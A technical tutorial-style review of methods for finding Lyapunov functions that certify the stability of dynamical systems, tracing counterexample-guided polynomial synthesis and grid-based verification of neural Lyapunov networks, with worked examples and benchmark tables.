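# Training neural Lyapunov functions with counterexamples, from level-set expansion to verified stability certificates

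## What a Lyapunov function proves, and why testing samples is not enough

A Lyapunov function is a mathematical certificate of stability. It assigns a number to every state of a system, zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. If that number falls along every path the system can take, the system ends up at rest. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the idea in 1892, and control engineers use it to show that a robot or a power grid returns to its intended state after a disturbance. Finding such a function for a nonlinear system is hard. In recent years, especially since 2018, researchers have trained neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions while searching for states that violate these conditions.

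A dynamical system is a rule for how a state x changes over time. The state is a list of numbers, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum. In continuous time, the rule is a differential equation, x' = f(x), where x' is the rate of change of x. In discrete time, it is an update, x_{t+1} = f(x_t). An equilibrium is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, and shifting the coordinates can always put it at the origin.

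Most engineered systems also take an input u, such as a motor torque, so that x' = f(x, u). A controller is a function π that computes the input from the current state. Substituting u = π(x) gives the closed loop, x' = f(x, π(x)), which has no free input. Stability is a property of this closed loop, including the neural network if the controller is one.

The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) distinguishes three grades of stability. An equilibrium is stable in the sense of Lyapunov if, for any chosen distance, trajectories that start close enough to it stay within that distance. It is asymptotically stable if they also converge to it, and exponentially stable if they do so at least as fast as a decaying exponential. The region of attraction (ROA) is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. For most robots this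 region is limited, so a hard enough push will make them fall over.

### The conditions and the proof

For most nonlinear systems, we can't write down the trajectories, so we can't calculate the ROA from a formula. Lyapunov's method avoids solving the equation. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, introduces the method with a damped pendulum. The pendulum's mechanical energy changes at the rate −bθ'², where b is the damping and θ' is the angular velocity. This rate is never positive, so the pendulum loses energy until it hangs still, whatever its exact path.

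A Lyapunov function V generalizes the energy. On a region D around the equilibrium it has to satisfy

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state in D;
- in continuous time, V'(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every state in D except the equilibrium;
- in discrete time, V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 at those same states.

Here V' is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. It can be computed from the gradient of V and the dynamics, without computing a trajectory. The pendulum's energy does not quite meet this strict condition, because its rate of change is zero at the top of each swing. LaSalle's theorem covers this case, but most of the neural methods require strict decrease and so don't need the theorem.

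Let S be the sublevel set of states in D where V ≤ ρ, for some ρ > 0. If S is closed, bounded and in the interior of D, then every trajectory that starts in S stays in S and converges to the equilibrium.

A trajectory that starts in S stays there. Suppose one leaves, and take the last moment before it does. The state is then on the edge of S but still strictly inside D, so V = ρ there. Since V' < 0 at that state, V drops below ρ immediately afterwards and the trajectory is still in S, a contradiction. *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Function for Outer Approximation* (2021) uses much the same argument by contradiction.

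V decreases along the trajectory and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c ≥ 0. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay in the part of S where V ≥ c. That set is closed and bounded and excludes the equilibrium, so the largest value of V' on it is a negative number −m. V would then fall by at least m per unit of time and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So c = 0, and the trajectory converges to the equilibrium because that is the only state in S where V = 0.

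The set S is therefore a certified ROA, meaning a proved subset of the true ROA. If V dips again far from the equilibrium, its sublevel set can have several separate pieces. For this reason, *SCORE* (2026), which concerns statistical estimates of ROAs, works with the connected piece that contains the equilibrium.

In discrete time, the first half of the argument is shorter but needs an extra assumption. If x is in S, V is lower at the next state and therefore still below ρ. But a discrete step can jump over the edge of D to a state that nobody checked. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore explicitly require the next state to lie in the checked region. They also require V to shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step, V(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x_t). With κ = 0.1, V is below one percent of its starting value after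 44 steps.

### One dimension, worked out

Take the system x' = −x + x³, which Tedrake uses for the same purpose, and the candidate V = x². The chain rule gives

V' = 2x(−x + x³) = 2x²(x² − 1).

This is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, zero at ±1 and positive for |x| > 1. Every sublevel set x² ≤ ρ with ρ < 1 is therefore a certified ROA, and together these sets fill the open interval (−1, 1).

The estimate is exact. The states ±1 are equilibria, so trajectories that start there stay there. Beyond them, the cubic term dominates. The equation has an explicit solution, in which a state that starts at 1.1 reaches infinity in about 0.88 units of time.

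### The region of interest is not the region of attraction

In practice D is usually a box, because verification programs take an explicit range for each variable as input. Yang and colleagues call this box the region of interest. In one dimension, if V falls everywhere in the box, every state in the box converges, because V has to rise on both sides of the equilibrium and so can fall only if the state moves inward. In two dimensions, V can fall everywhere in the box even though some states in it don't converge.

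A system that recurs throughout this literature shows why:

x' = −x + xy, y' = −y.

Let the box be all states with x and y between −10 and 10, and let V = x² + 30y². Then V' = 2x²(y − 1) − 60y². Since y − 1 never exceeds y²/4 and x² is at most 100, the first term is at most 50y². So V' ≤ −10y², which is negative unless y = 0, where V' = −2x². V therefore falls at every state in the box except the equilibrium.

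Consider a trajectory that starts at x = 1, y = 8, well inside the box. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives the exact solution, x(t) = x₀ e^(−t) e^(y₀(1 − e^(−t))) and y(t) = y₀ e^(−t), which shows x climbing to about 137 before it turns back. V rises from 1,921 at the start to about 18,800 at the turning point, which is possible because V need not decrease outside the box. This trajectory does return, since the system is stable from every starting point, but the check over the box is no evidence of that. A system with the same equations inside the box and different ones outside would pass the same check, yet could keep the state from ever returning.

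The check does certify any sublevel set of V that fits inside the box. Here the level can be raised to just under 100, which gives a flat ellipse reaching almost to x = ±10 but only to about y = ±1.8. This ellipse covers about 14 percent of the box. A different V would cover more, and much of the later work is about making the certified set larger.

A sublevel set may also extend beyond the box, provided trajectories cannot leave the box there. In continuous time, this means the motion must not point outward on the parts of the box's boundary where V is below the chosen level. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give this condition in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on one such verification program.

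### Two classical baselines

Before neural networks, engineers mostly got V from one of two methods, and nearly every neural paper compares itself with them.

The first is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). It approximates the dynamics as linear near the equilibrium and computes the linear controller that minimizes a running quadratic cost on deviation and effort. The remaining cost from state x onward is xᵀSx, where S is a positive definite matrix, and this function is a candidate V for the original nonlinear system. If a controller already exists, one can linearize the closed loop to x' = Ax, choose any positive definite matrix Q, and solve PA + AᵀP = −Q for P. The candidate is then xᵀPx. In the scalar example, A = −1, so choosing Q = 1 gives V = x²/2, which recovers the whole ROA.

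That success is a little misleading, because the sublevel sets of a quadratic function are ellipsoids, and in one dimension every ellipsoid is an interval. In higher dimensions a true ROA can be bent or lopsided, and the largest ellipsoid inside it may miss most of it. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) calls this a shape mismatch. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) points out that the LQR controller's guarantee holds only in a small neighborhood where the linear approximation is accurate.

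The second method, sum-of-squares (SOS) programming, lets V be a polynomial of higher degree. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative, and a computer can search for such a decomposition by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization. To prove decrease only on the sublevel set V ≤ ρ, one looks for a multiplier λ(x), itself a sum of squares, such that −V' + λ(V − ρ) is also a sum of squares. For the scalar example λ = 2x² works:

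−V' + 2x²(x² − ρ) = 2(1 − ρ)x².

The right-hand side is positive for every ρ < 1 and x ≠ 0. Wherever x² ≤ ρ, the second term on the left is zero or negative, so −V' must be positive at all of the infinitely many nonzero states in that region.

SOS has several limitations. It requires polynomial dynamics. Tedrake shows that most robots' equations can be written this way, at least as ratios of polynomials, if sines and cosines are treated as separate variables, but systems with neural controllers fit this form less easily. The user must also fix the degree in advance, and some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. The computation grows quickly with the number of variables. Testing a polynomial of degree six requires a 10-by-10 matrix in two variables and a 455-by-455 matrix in twelve. Chang and colleagues add that the solvers are numerically sensitive, so their answers may not fully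 satisfy the conditions. Tedrake nevertheless finds SOS surprisingly effective, because a system with one Lyapunov function has many others close to it.

Some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) presents a simple one and traces the failure to fast growth far from the origin. The two-variable system above, for example, has the Lyapunov function log(1 + x²) + y² but no polynomial one. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* shows that no ratio of polynomials works for it either.

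It is less clear how much this matters for a bounded region. V = x² + cy² decreases along trajectories throughout any region with |x| ≤ R once c exceeds R²/4, but no single c works for every R. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* also cites a general result by Peet that polynomial systems have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions if they are exponentially stable near the equilibrium.

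*A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) gives a newer, stronger counterexample: a stable cubic system in the plane that has no polynomial Lyapunov function, and no real-analytic one on any neighborhood of the origin, however small. Real-analytic functions equal their own power series, and they include neural networks with tanh activations. Such a network therefore cannot be a Lyapunov function for this system, at least if the proof must hold all the way to the equilibrium.

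### Why zero loss on samples proves nothing

A neural network V with parameters θ frees the user from choosing a degree or a shape. The learning problem is then to find θ such that for all states x in the region, apart from the equilibrium, V(x) > 0 and V'(x) < 0. Chang and colleagues, who train the controller at the same time, write this as a minimax problem: choose the parameters to minimize the worst value, over all states x, of

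max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V'(x)) + V(0)².

Gradient descent cannot evaluate a worst case over infinitely many states, so the learner minimizes the average of the same expression over N sampled states. Chang and colleagues call this average the empirical Lyapunov risk. A true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but a function with zero risk may not be a Lyapunov function, as the scalar example shows. The region of interest is [−1.1, 1.1], and the six sampled states are ±0.3, ±0.6 and ±0.9. The last two rows are states that the sample omits.

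| State | V' = 2x²(x² − 1) | Decrease condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ±0.3 | −0.164 | holds |
| ±0.6 | −0.461 | holds |
| ±0.9 | −0.308 | holds |
| ±1.05 | +0.226 | fails |
| ±1.1 | +0.508 | fails |

The empirical risk of V = x² is zero, so gradient descent would stop here, although the worst case over the box is 0.508. Even the constant function V = 0 has zero risk under this formula, which is one reason some methods train with a safety margin.

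Drawing more samples makes a failure easier to find, but samples alone cannot prove that none exists. The failing states fill one eleventh of the box, and six random draws miss them all with probability 56 percent. If the box shrinks to [−1.001, 1.001], even a hundred random draws miss them all about nine times in ten. The largest V' in a sample can never exceed the largest V' in the region, so any error makes the region look safer than it is. Dense grids quickly become impractical, because a grid with six points per axis has 36 points in two dimensions and about 2.2 billion in twelve. A grid can support a proof if one also bounds how fast the decrease in V can change between neighboring points, as Richards and colleagues do.

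SciML's *Estimating the Region of Attraction*, a tutorial for a Julia software package, trains a small neural V for this same scalar system on a grid with spacing 0.1 over [−2, 2]. Sampling on a grid a hundred times finer then gives an estimated ROA of (−0.788, 0.821). This estimate lies inside the true interval, but we can confirm that only because the true interval is known, and for a system whose true ROA is unknown, the same output would be a plausible guess.

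Li and colleagues point out that the Lyapunov condition has to hold over the entire domain, whereas ordinary machine learning can tolerate a few errors on the test set.

### The learner and the verifier

The usual answer is to split the work. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a learner proposes a candidate and a verifier either proves it or returns states where it fails. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, describe the loop in its generic form:

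1. Draw a random set of sample states.
2. Train V by gradient descent until the conditions hold, with a small margin, at every sample.
3. Ask the verifier whether any state in the region has V ≤ 0 or V' ≥ 0, leaving out the equilibrium.
4. If there is one, add it to the samples and return to step 2. If the verifier proves that there is none, stop: V is a Lyapunov function on the whole region.

Step 3 turns a statement about all states into a search for a single state that violates it, which suits existing solvers. A sound verifier covers the entire region, so if it finds no counterexample, the statement is proved for that region. A falsifier that only follows gradients towards a violation can also supply counterexamples, but it may miss some, so finding none does not prove the statement. The learner needs no guarantee, since a bad candidate only wastes time.

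Abate and colleagues demonstrate the loop on the two-variable system above, over a disc of radius 100, using a network with two hidden neurons that square their inputs. The first candidate satisfies the conditions at all the random samples, but the verifier finds a state where it fails. Retraining produces a second candidate, which fails at a different state, and then a third, which passes. This proves that V decreases throughout the disc, but not that trajectories stay inside it. For example, a trajectory starting at x = 1, y = 10 reaches x ≈ 810 before it returns. Abate and colleagues also add random points around each counterexample, because a learner given only one or two new states tends to overfit them and then fail at states right next to them.

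The loop may never end, as the scalar example shows. On the box [−1.1, 1.1], no candidate can pass, because x' = 0 at x = 1 and therefore V' = 0 there for every V. A flexible network can satisfy the decrease condition at 1.05 by sloping downward there, and can bend again to satisfy it at the next counterexample, but the condition will always fail at some state at or near 1. On the box [−0.9, 0.9], the verifier accepts V = x² in the first round. The loop has no test for whether the region is too large or the network needs more training, so someone has to choose the region well or let the method find it.

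## Counterexample loops with polynomial candidates, 2014 to 2019

The learner-verifier loop is several years older than its neural form. In the early versions, V was a polynomial with a fixed list of terms, and the learner only had to find the coefficients. This restriction limits which functions the loop can find, but makes it possible to prove that the loop ends.

### Linear constraints from simulations

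Suppose V is a weighted sum of chosen functions,

V(x) = c₁g₁(x) + … + c_r g_r(x).

The functions g, usually monomials such as x², xy and y², form the template, and the r coefficients are unknown. At any given state each g is a number, so the requirement V(x) > 0 is a linear inequality in the coefficients. If a simulated trajectory passes through x and a moment later through z, the decrease condition V(z) − V(x) < 0 is also a linear inequality, and writing it down doesn't require the system's equations. A linear program can then find coefficients that satisfy all the inequalities, or show that none exist.

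Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues built a loop on this idea in *Simulation-guided Lyapunov Analysis for Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2014). (Hybrid systems switch between several sets of equations.) They simulate some trajectories, solve a linear program for a candidate V, and run a falsifier that searches for states where V fails to decrease. Each state it finds adds inequalities to the next linear program. Once the falsifier stops finding violations, a solver checks the conditions over the whole region. This check is slow, so they run it only on candidates that have passed the quicker search. Topcu and colleagues had already used simulations in the search for V, but they did not feed counterexamples back into it.

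In *Discovering Forward Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Kapinski and Deshmukh use more sampling instead of a solver for the final check. They use candidate Lyapunov functions to propose sets that a discrete-time system never leaves once inside, test finitely many states in each set, and derive how closely spaced those states must be for the test to prove that the system stays in the set.

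### Choosing the controller as well

The problem is harder if the controller is also unknown. A control Lyapunov function is a V that some permitted input can decrease at every state except the equilibrium:

min over u of ∇V(x)·f(x, u) < 0.

If the input enters the equations linearly, a formula by Eduardo Sontag computes a suitable u from V, so finding V also yields a controller.

Hadi Ravanbakhsh and Sriram Sankaranarayanan first searched for such functions in 2015 with only a learner and a verifier, for systems that a controller steers by switching between modes. In that setting, a counterexample x requires V to decrease at x under at least one mode but doesn't determine which. With two modes, each counterexample gives two alternative inequalities, so 20 counterexamples give about a million combinations. Finding coefficients that satisfy at least one inequality for every counterexample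 is NP-hard.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, removed the choice by adding a demonstrator, an existing controller that the learner can query at any state. Their demonstrator used model predictive control (MPC), which plans a sequence of inputs over a limited horizon, applies the first one and plans again. MPC often works well but is slow and usually comes without a proof. Here it only has to run offline, at the counterexamples.

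In each round, the learner picks coefficients for V that satisfy all the inequalities so far. If the verifier finds a state x where V fails, the demonstrator supplies its input u for that state, and the learner adds two inequalities, V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x)·f(x, u) < 0. Both are linear in the coefficients because x and u are fixed. A bad input from the demonstrator can make the search fail, but it can't cause an invalid V to be accepted, because the verifier checks every candidate against the dynamics.

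### One cut, worked out

Two coefficients and no controller are enough to show the geometry. Take the system x' = −x + xy, y' = −y from the previous section, on the box where x and y lie between −3 and 3. Let V = ax² + by², with a and b between 0 and 1, so that the possible pairs (a, b) fill a unit square. The derivative is

V' = 2ax²(y − 1) − 2by².

The learner starts at the center of the square, a = b = 0.5. Suppose the verifier returns the state (2, 2), where V' = 4 − 4 = 0, so V fails to decrease. For general coefficients, V' at this state is 8a − 8b, so every acceptable pair has b > a. This one counterexample rules out half of the square, including many candidates the learner never tried.

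The remaining region is a triangle, and its center, a = 1/3, b = 2/3, is the next candidate. It fails at (3, 2), where V' = 18a − 8b = 2/3. This counterexample requires b > 2.25a, which leaves a smaller triangle with two ninths of the original square's area. Its center is a = 4/27, b = 2/3, and the resulting V decreases everywhere in the box except at the equilibrium.

A badly placed candidate can lead to a counterexample that rules out few other candidates. If the learner had started at a = 0.9, b = 0.1, the verifier could have returned the state (0.7, 2), which gives the constraint b > 0.1225a and removes only 6 percent of the square.

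### Why the loop has to end

Each inequality keeps only the coefficients on one side of a plane, so the remaining set is always convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The rejected candidate lies outside the new set, so some plane through the candidate has the whole new set on one side. If the candidate was near the center of the previous set, even the least favorable plane removes a substantial share of that set.

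The longer version of the work, *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018), derives a bound from this. The learner always picks the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. After each cut, the largest ellipsoid that fits has at most 8/9 of the previous one's volume, by a known result in convex optimization.

Let all coefficients start between −Δ and Δ. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius Δ. The learner gives up once the ellipsoid has less volume than a ball of some small radius δ. Volume in r dimensions scales with the r-th power of the radius, so after k rounds it is enough that (8/9)^k Δ^r < δ^r, which gives

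k > r · ln(Δ/δ) / ln(9/8).

The number of rounds grows only in proportion to the number of coefficients. With the values used in the experiments, Δ = 100 and δ = 0.001, this comes to about 98 rounds per coefficient.

Suppose there is a ball of radius δ in which every choice of coefficients satisfies the conditions at every state under the demonstrator's inputs. A cut removes only coefficients that fail at some state, so no counterexample can remove any part of this ball. The ellipsoid therefore can't become smaller than the ball, and the loop must find a valid V before the limit.

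The argument assumes that the template is fixed and the coefficients are bounded, that the demonstrator is compatible with some V in the template by the margin δ, and that the verifier always returns an answer. If the loop stops without finding a V, this proves only that no such V exists for this template and this demonstrator. A different demonstrator might still lead to a solution. The bound does not cover how long each round takes.

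Without the margin, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan obtain a weaker bound that grows with r² and depends on the volume of the whole remaining set, which is very hard to compute. Later work on piecewise-affine systems uses a different center, the analytic center. For systems with unknown equations, *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) also treats the learner's task as a convex feasibility problem and solves it with a cutting-plane method.

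### Why network weights break the argument

In a neural network, V is generally not linear in the weights, and the set of good weights is generally not convex. A network with two neurons is enough to show this. Let

V(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x),

where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and zero otherwise. For the scalar system x' = −x + x³ on the interval [−0.9, 0.9], the weights (1, −1) give V = |x|, which is a valid Lyapunov function, at least if one accepts the kink at zero. Swapping the two neurons gives the weights (−1, 1) and exactly the same function. Halfway between them lie the weights (0, 0), for which V is zero everywhere.

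The verifier would reject (0, 0), but the learner can't draw a line through it and discard one side, because there are valid weights on both sides of every such line. It could instead discard only the weights that fail at the counterexample, but the remaining set would have no useful center, and finding a point in it would be a hard optimization problem. Gradient descent often solves such problems in practice, but it has no comparable bound on the number of rounds.

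The cutting argument still applies to a neural network if all layers except the last are frozen, because V is then linear in the last layer's weights, but the frozen layers become another fixed template. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan suggest neural networks as an extension, and warn that generating candidates would take more computation and that convergence guarantees would be weaker.

### Which systems the loop could handle

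All the experiments used quadratic templates. The table lists the fastest successful run for each of six systems. The guaranteed limit comes from the formula above, with one coefficient for each quadratic monomial.

| System | States | Coefficients | Guaranteed limit on rounds | Rounds used | Demonstrations | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart on a spring with a rotating arm (TORA) | 4 | 10 | 978 | 76 | 19 | 8 |
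| Inverted pendulum on a cart | 4 | 10 | 978 | 50 | 34 | 19 |
| Bicycle-like robot | 4 | 10 | 978 | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| Ducted fan, forward flight | 4 | 10 | 978 | 64 | 4 | 10 |
| Ducted fan, hovering | 6 | 21 | 2,053 | 124 | 57 | 47 |
| "Bicycle × 2" | 8 | 36 | 3,519 | 81 | 30 | 46 |

The loop always finished far below its limit. The eight-state result is probably a little less impressive than it looks, since the system, judging by its name, seems to be two copies of the four-state robot rather than eight tightly coupled variables.

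The method's success seems to have depended on the demonstrator, since the earlier loop without one solved none of the benchmark problems within two hours. Using counterexamples to choose states also mattered. When Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan drew states at random instead, the single bicycle was the only problem on which all ten trials succeeded, and those trials needed between 55 and 1,883 demonstrations, compared with 7 with counterexamples. Every random trial for the hovering fan and "Bicycle × 2" ran out of time.

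The choice of center also mattered on "Bicycle × 2", where using the center of the largest ball instead of the largest ellipsoid raised the number of rounds from 81 to 759. Having the verifier find the worst violation, rather than any violation, lowered the number of rounds to 66 but increased the total time from 46 to 133 minutes because each search took longer.

The forward-flight result shows that the assumptions behind the bound are sufficient but not necessary. In the random trials, the demonstrations soon became inconsistent with every quadratic V, so the template probably contains no V that matches this demonstrator everywhere. The counterexample loop still found a valid V after querying the demonstrator at only four states.

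### What the polynomial template cost

The verifier was the main bottleneck, taking 43 of the 46 minutes on "Bicycle × 2". It treats products of variables, such as x² and xy, as separate unknowns in a matrix and drops some of the links between them, which makes the check a semidefinite program. Every state corresponds to one of these matrices, so if no matrix violates the conditions, no state does. But some matrices correspond to no state, and if one of them violates the conditions, the verifier can reject a valid V. The learner can still train on this spurious counterexample, because the resulting inequalities remain linear in V's coefficients.

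Keeping more of the links makes the check more precise but usually larger. On the TORA benchmark, the loop failed after 118 rounds at one precision setting and succeeded after 76 at the next. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan also considered solvers such as dReal, which can handle sines and exponentials directly, but found that they did not scale to these benchmarks.

The semidefinite check needs polynomial dynamics, so sines, cosines and fractions were replaced with low-degree polynomials. For the bicycle, θ replaced sin θ, which gives an error of 0.16 at θ = 1, the edge of the checked region. The proof therefore applies to the simplified equations, and extending it to the original ones would require a bound on this error.

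Several of the proofs also establish something weaker than asymptotic stability. For the bicycle and both ducted-fan problems, they show that the state reaches a small region around the target without leaving a safe set on the way. V need not decrease inside that region, so the state may never settle exactly at the target. For the pendulum, the proof shows only that the state stays in the safe set.

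No polynomial template works for some systems. A unicycle, for example, has no smooth control Lyapunov function for stabilization at a point, because no continuous feedback can stabilize it there. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan instead kept it close to a planned path, using a V that also depends on time. Where a polynomial V does exist, the theory gives no limit on the degree it might need, and raising the degree can make the search much longer. With eight variables, going from quadratic terms to all terms of degree two to four increases the number of coefficients from 36 to 486, and the guaranteed maximum number of rounds from about 3,500 to about 47,500.

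Work on polynomial candidates continued after neural networks became common. In *Learning-enabled Polynomial Lyapunov Function Synthesis via High-Accuracy Counterexample-Guided Framework*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025) train a network whose output is a polynomial in the state. They expand the output into standard polynomial form, search for a sum-of-squares (SOS) proof, and use counterexamples to guide the next round of training. The user no longer has to guess which terms matter, and an SOS verifier can still check the result. In their experiments, the method outperformed both traditional SOS and a neural method that trains polynomial networks and checks them with an SMT solver.

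Here, training replaces the coefficient cuts, so the termination bound no longer applies. The verifier still depends on semidefinite programming. Li and colleagues argue that such verifiers scale poorly partly because they make limited use of graphics processors, which can check many small regions in parallel.

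## Growing a certified level set: the Lyapunov neural network of 2018

The polynomial loops searched for a V that was valid on a region chosen beforehand. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Toronto instead started from a given V and looked for the largest sublevel set on which they could prove that V decreases, checking the decrease condition on a grid of states. In 2018, the ETH researchers replaced the given V with a neural network and trained it to enlarge the certified set.

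### Certifying a V that is already given

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) considers a system whose equations are only partly known. The engineer has an approximate model, a controller and a Lyapunov function V. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value at each state along with its uncertainty, estimates the approximate model's error from measurements. This gives an upper bound on V' at each state that holds with high probability. The algorithm then finds the largest level c such that this bound is negative enough at every grid point with V ≤ c. It takes its next measurement at the most uncertain state inside that set, where the controller can still bring the system back, and repeats.

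They tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum with too little torque to recover from beyond 30 degrees. The approximate model had no friction and a mass of 0.1 kg instead of 0.15 kg. V was the quadratic function from LQR. With this model alone, the estimated safe set included states from which the simulated pendulum falls. After 100 measurements, the estimate lay inside the true safe set.

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues moved to discrete time and also trained the controller, a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. For V they used the controller's value function, which is the total future cost from each state. If a step from x costs r(x), then V(x) = r(x) + V(f(x)), so V falls by r(x) at every step, and r(x) is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. In practice they computed an approximate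 value function that discounts later costs. This equation doesn't hold exactly for that function, so they still had to check that it decreases.

In both papers, the certification step can change only the level c. If V fails to decrease at some state where V = 0.3, then c has to stay below 0.3, even if many safe states lie beyond that level in other directions. Richards and colleagues set out to remove this shape mismatch, which can get much worse as the dimension grows. If the true ROA were a box, the largest ellipsoid inside it would cover 79 percent of it in two dimensions but only 8 percent in six. The sublevel sets of a given quadratic V may cover even less, because they are all ellipsoids of one shape.

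### Why a finite grid can prove something about every state

The grid check relies on a limit to how fast the decrease can change between neighboring states. Write ΔV(x) = V(f(x)) − V(x) for the change in V over one step of the closed loop. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them. Suppose ΔV has Lipschitz constant L, and every state in the region is within a distance τ of some grid point. The check requires

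ΔV(g) < −Lτ at every grid point g.

For any other state x with nearest grid point g, ΔV(x) ≤ ΔV(g) + Lτ < 0, so V also decreases at x.

The constant L comes from the constants of V, the dynamics and the controller. Moving the state by τ changes the controller's input by at most L_π τ. The state and input together move by at most (1 + L_π)τ, if distance means the sum of the changes in all coordinates. The next state then moves by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and V there changes by at most L_V times that. V(x) itself changes by at most L_V τ. Adding these gives the formula that Berkenkamp and colleagues use:

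L = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V.

A controller that reacts more sharply has a larger L_π and therefore needs a finer grid.

The scalar system x' = −x + x³ with V = x² illustrates the effect of the margin. In continuous time, the same argument applies to V' = 2x²(x² − 1), whose Lipschitz constant on [−1, 1] is 4. With a grid spacing of 0.01, τ is 0.005, so V' must be below −0.02 at each grid point. The points from 0.11 to 0.99 and their mirror images pass, which proves that V decreases wherever |x| is between 0.105 and 0.995. The check therefore loses very little at the outer edge, where the true limit is 1.

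Near the equilibrium, however, the 21 grid points from −0.10 to 0.10 all fail, although V decreases at every one of them except zero. V' is close to −2x² there, so its magnitude is too small to exceed the margin. Halving the width of this failing region takes about four times as many grid points. A local Lipschitz constant for each grid cell works better, because V' changes slowly near zero. In this example, only −0.01, 0 and 0.01 would then fail.

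The equilibrium itself can never satisfy the decrease condition, because ΔV(0) = 0. A separate argument, for example one based on the linearized system, has to show that states near it converge. That is enough, because V decreases at every step outside this neighborhood, so the state eventually enters it. The documentation of the group's code library, safe_learning, describes an optional input for such a set of states already known to be safe. In one of the library's pendulum examples, this set is a disc that covers about 3 percent of the grid.

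The 2017 theorem also leaves a small gap at the edge of the certified set. It requires the check only at grid points with V ≤ c, but the grid point nearest a state just inside the edge may lie just outside. Certifying the slightly lower level c − L_V τ closes this gap, because the grid point nearest any state below that level satisfies V ≤ c.

### What the grid costs

The check is simple. It evaluates the dynamics once and V twice at each grid point, and it can run in parallel. The difficulty is the number of points. The table assumes 200 points per axis and a computer that checks a million points per second.

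| State variables | Grid points | Time for one check | Points needed to refine one cell 16-fold per axis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.04 seconds | 256 |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 27 minutes | 65,536 |
| 6 | 6.4 × 10^13 | 2 years | 16.8 million |

These figures are for a single candidate V, and training needs a new check whenever the network changes. They also understate how quickly the computation grows with dimension. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, τ is half the grid spacing times the number of state variables. At the same spacing, the required margin is therefore three times as large in six dimensions as in two.

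Even in two dimensions, 200 points per axis may be too few. The notebook for the 2016 pendulum experiment, *inverted pendulum*, uses 500 per axis, or 250,000 in total, because the conservative theoretical Lipschitz constant requires a very fine grid. The later pendulum example in *safe learning* uses 3,001 per axis, or about 9 million in total. The same spacing in four dimensions would need about 8 × 10^13 points.

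An adaptive grid starts coarser and adds points only where V decreases by too little to pass the check. In that example, the adaptive grid starts with 501 points per axis and can refine a cell up to 16-fold along each axis. This saves a lot of computation where V falls steeply, but the computation needed to refine a cell still grows exponentially with dimension, as the last column shows. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this "curse of dimensionality" and suggest adaptive grids for larger systems.

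Neural networks make the problem harder because their Lipschitz constants are difficult to bound tightly. The usual method multiplies the constants of the layers, so three layers with constants of 3 give a bound of 27. The network may never amplify a change by that much, because the directions one layer stretches most may not be those the next layer stretches most. If the bound on L is ten times too large, the grid has to be ten times finer along each axis, which requires 100 times as many points in two dimensions and a million times as many in six.

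### A network that is positive by construction

A generic network can violate either Lyapunov condition, so its training loss has to enforce both. Richards and colleagues designed their network so that V is positive for any choice of weights, leaving only the decrease condition to train and check.

They started from the form of a sum-of-squares V, which is m(x)ᵀQm(x), where m(x) is a fixed list of monomials and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix. This equals the squared length of the vector Q^(1/2)m(x). They replaced that vector with the output of a neural network φ:

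V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x).

A squared length is never negative, so V could fail to be positive only if φ mapped some state other than the origin to zero. To prevent this, each layer has to send zero to zero and everything else to something nonzero. The layers have no bias terms, and the activation function, such as tanh or leaky ReLU, is zero only at zero. (An ordinary ReLU wouldn't work, because it sends all negative numbers to zero.) Each weight matrix has the form

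W = [ GᵀG + εI ; H ],

with the first block stacked on top of the second. The entries of G and H are free parameters, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small positive constant. For any nonzero vector v,

vᵀ(GᵀG + εI)v = |Gv|² + ε|v|² > 0.

So the top block can't map v to zero, and neither can W. Applying this layer by layer shows that φ(x) = 0 only at x = 0.

This construction requires each layer to be at least as wide as the one before it, because a matrix that reduces the dimension always maps some nonzero vector to zero. A network with random weights is already positive, but its value need not decrease along trajectories.

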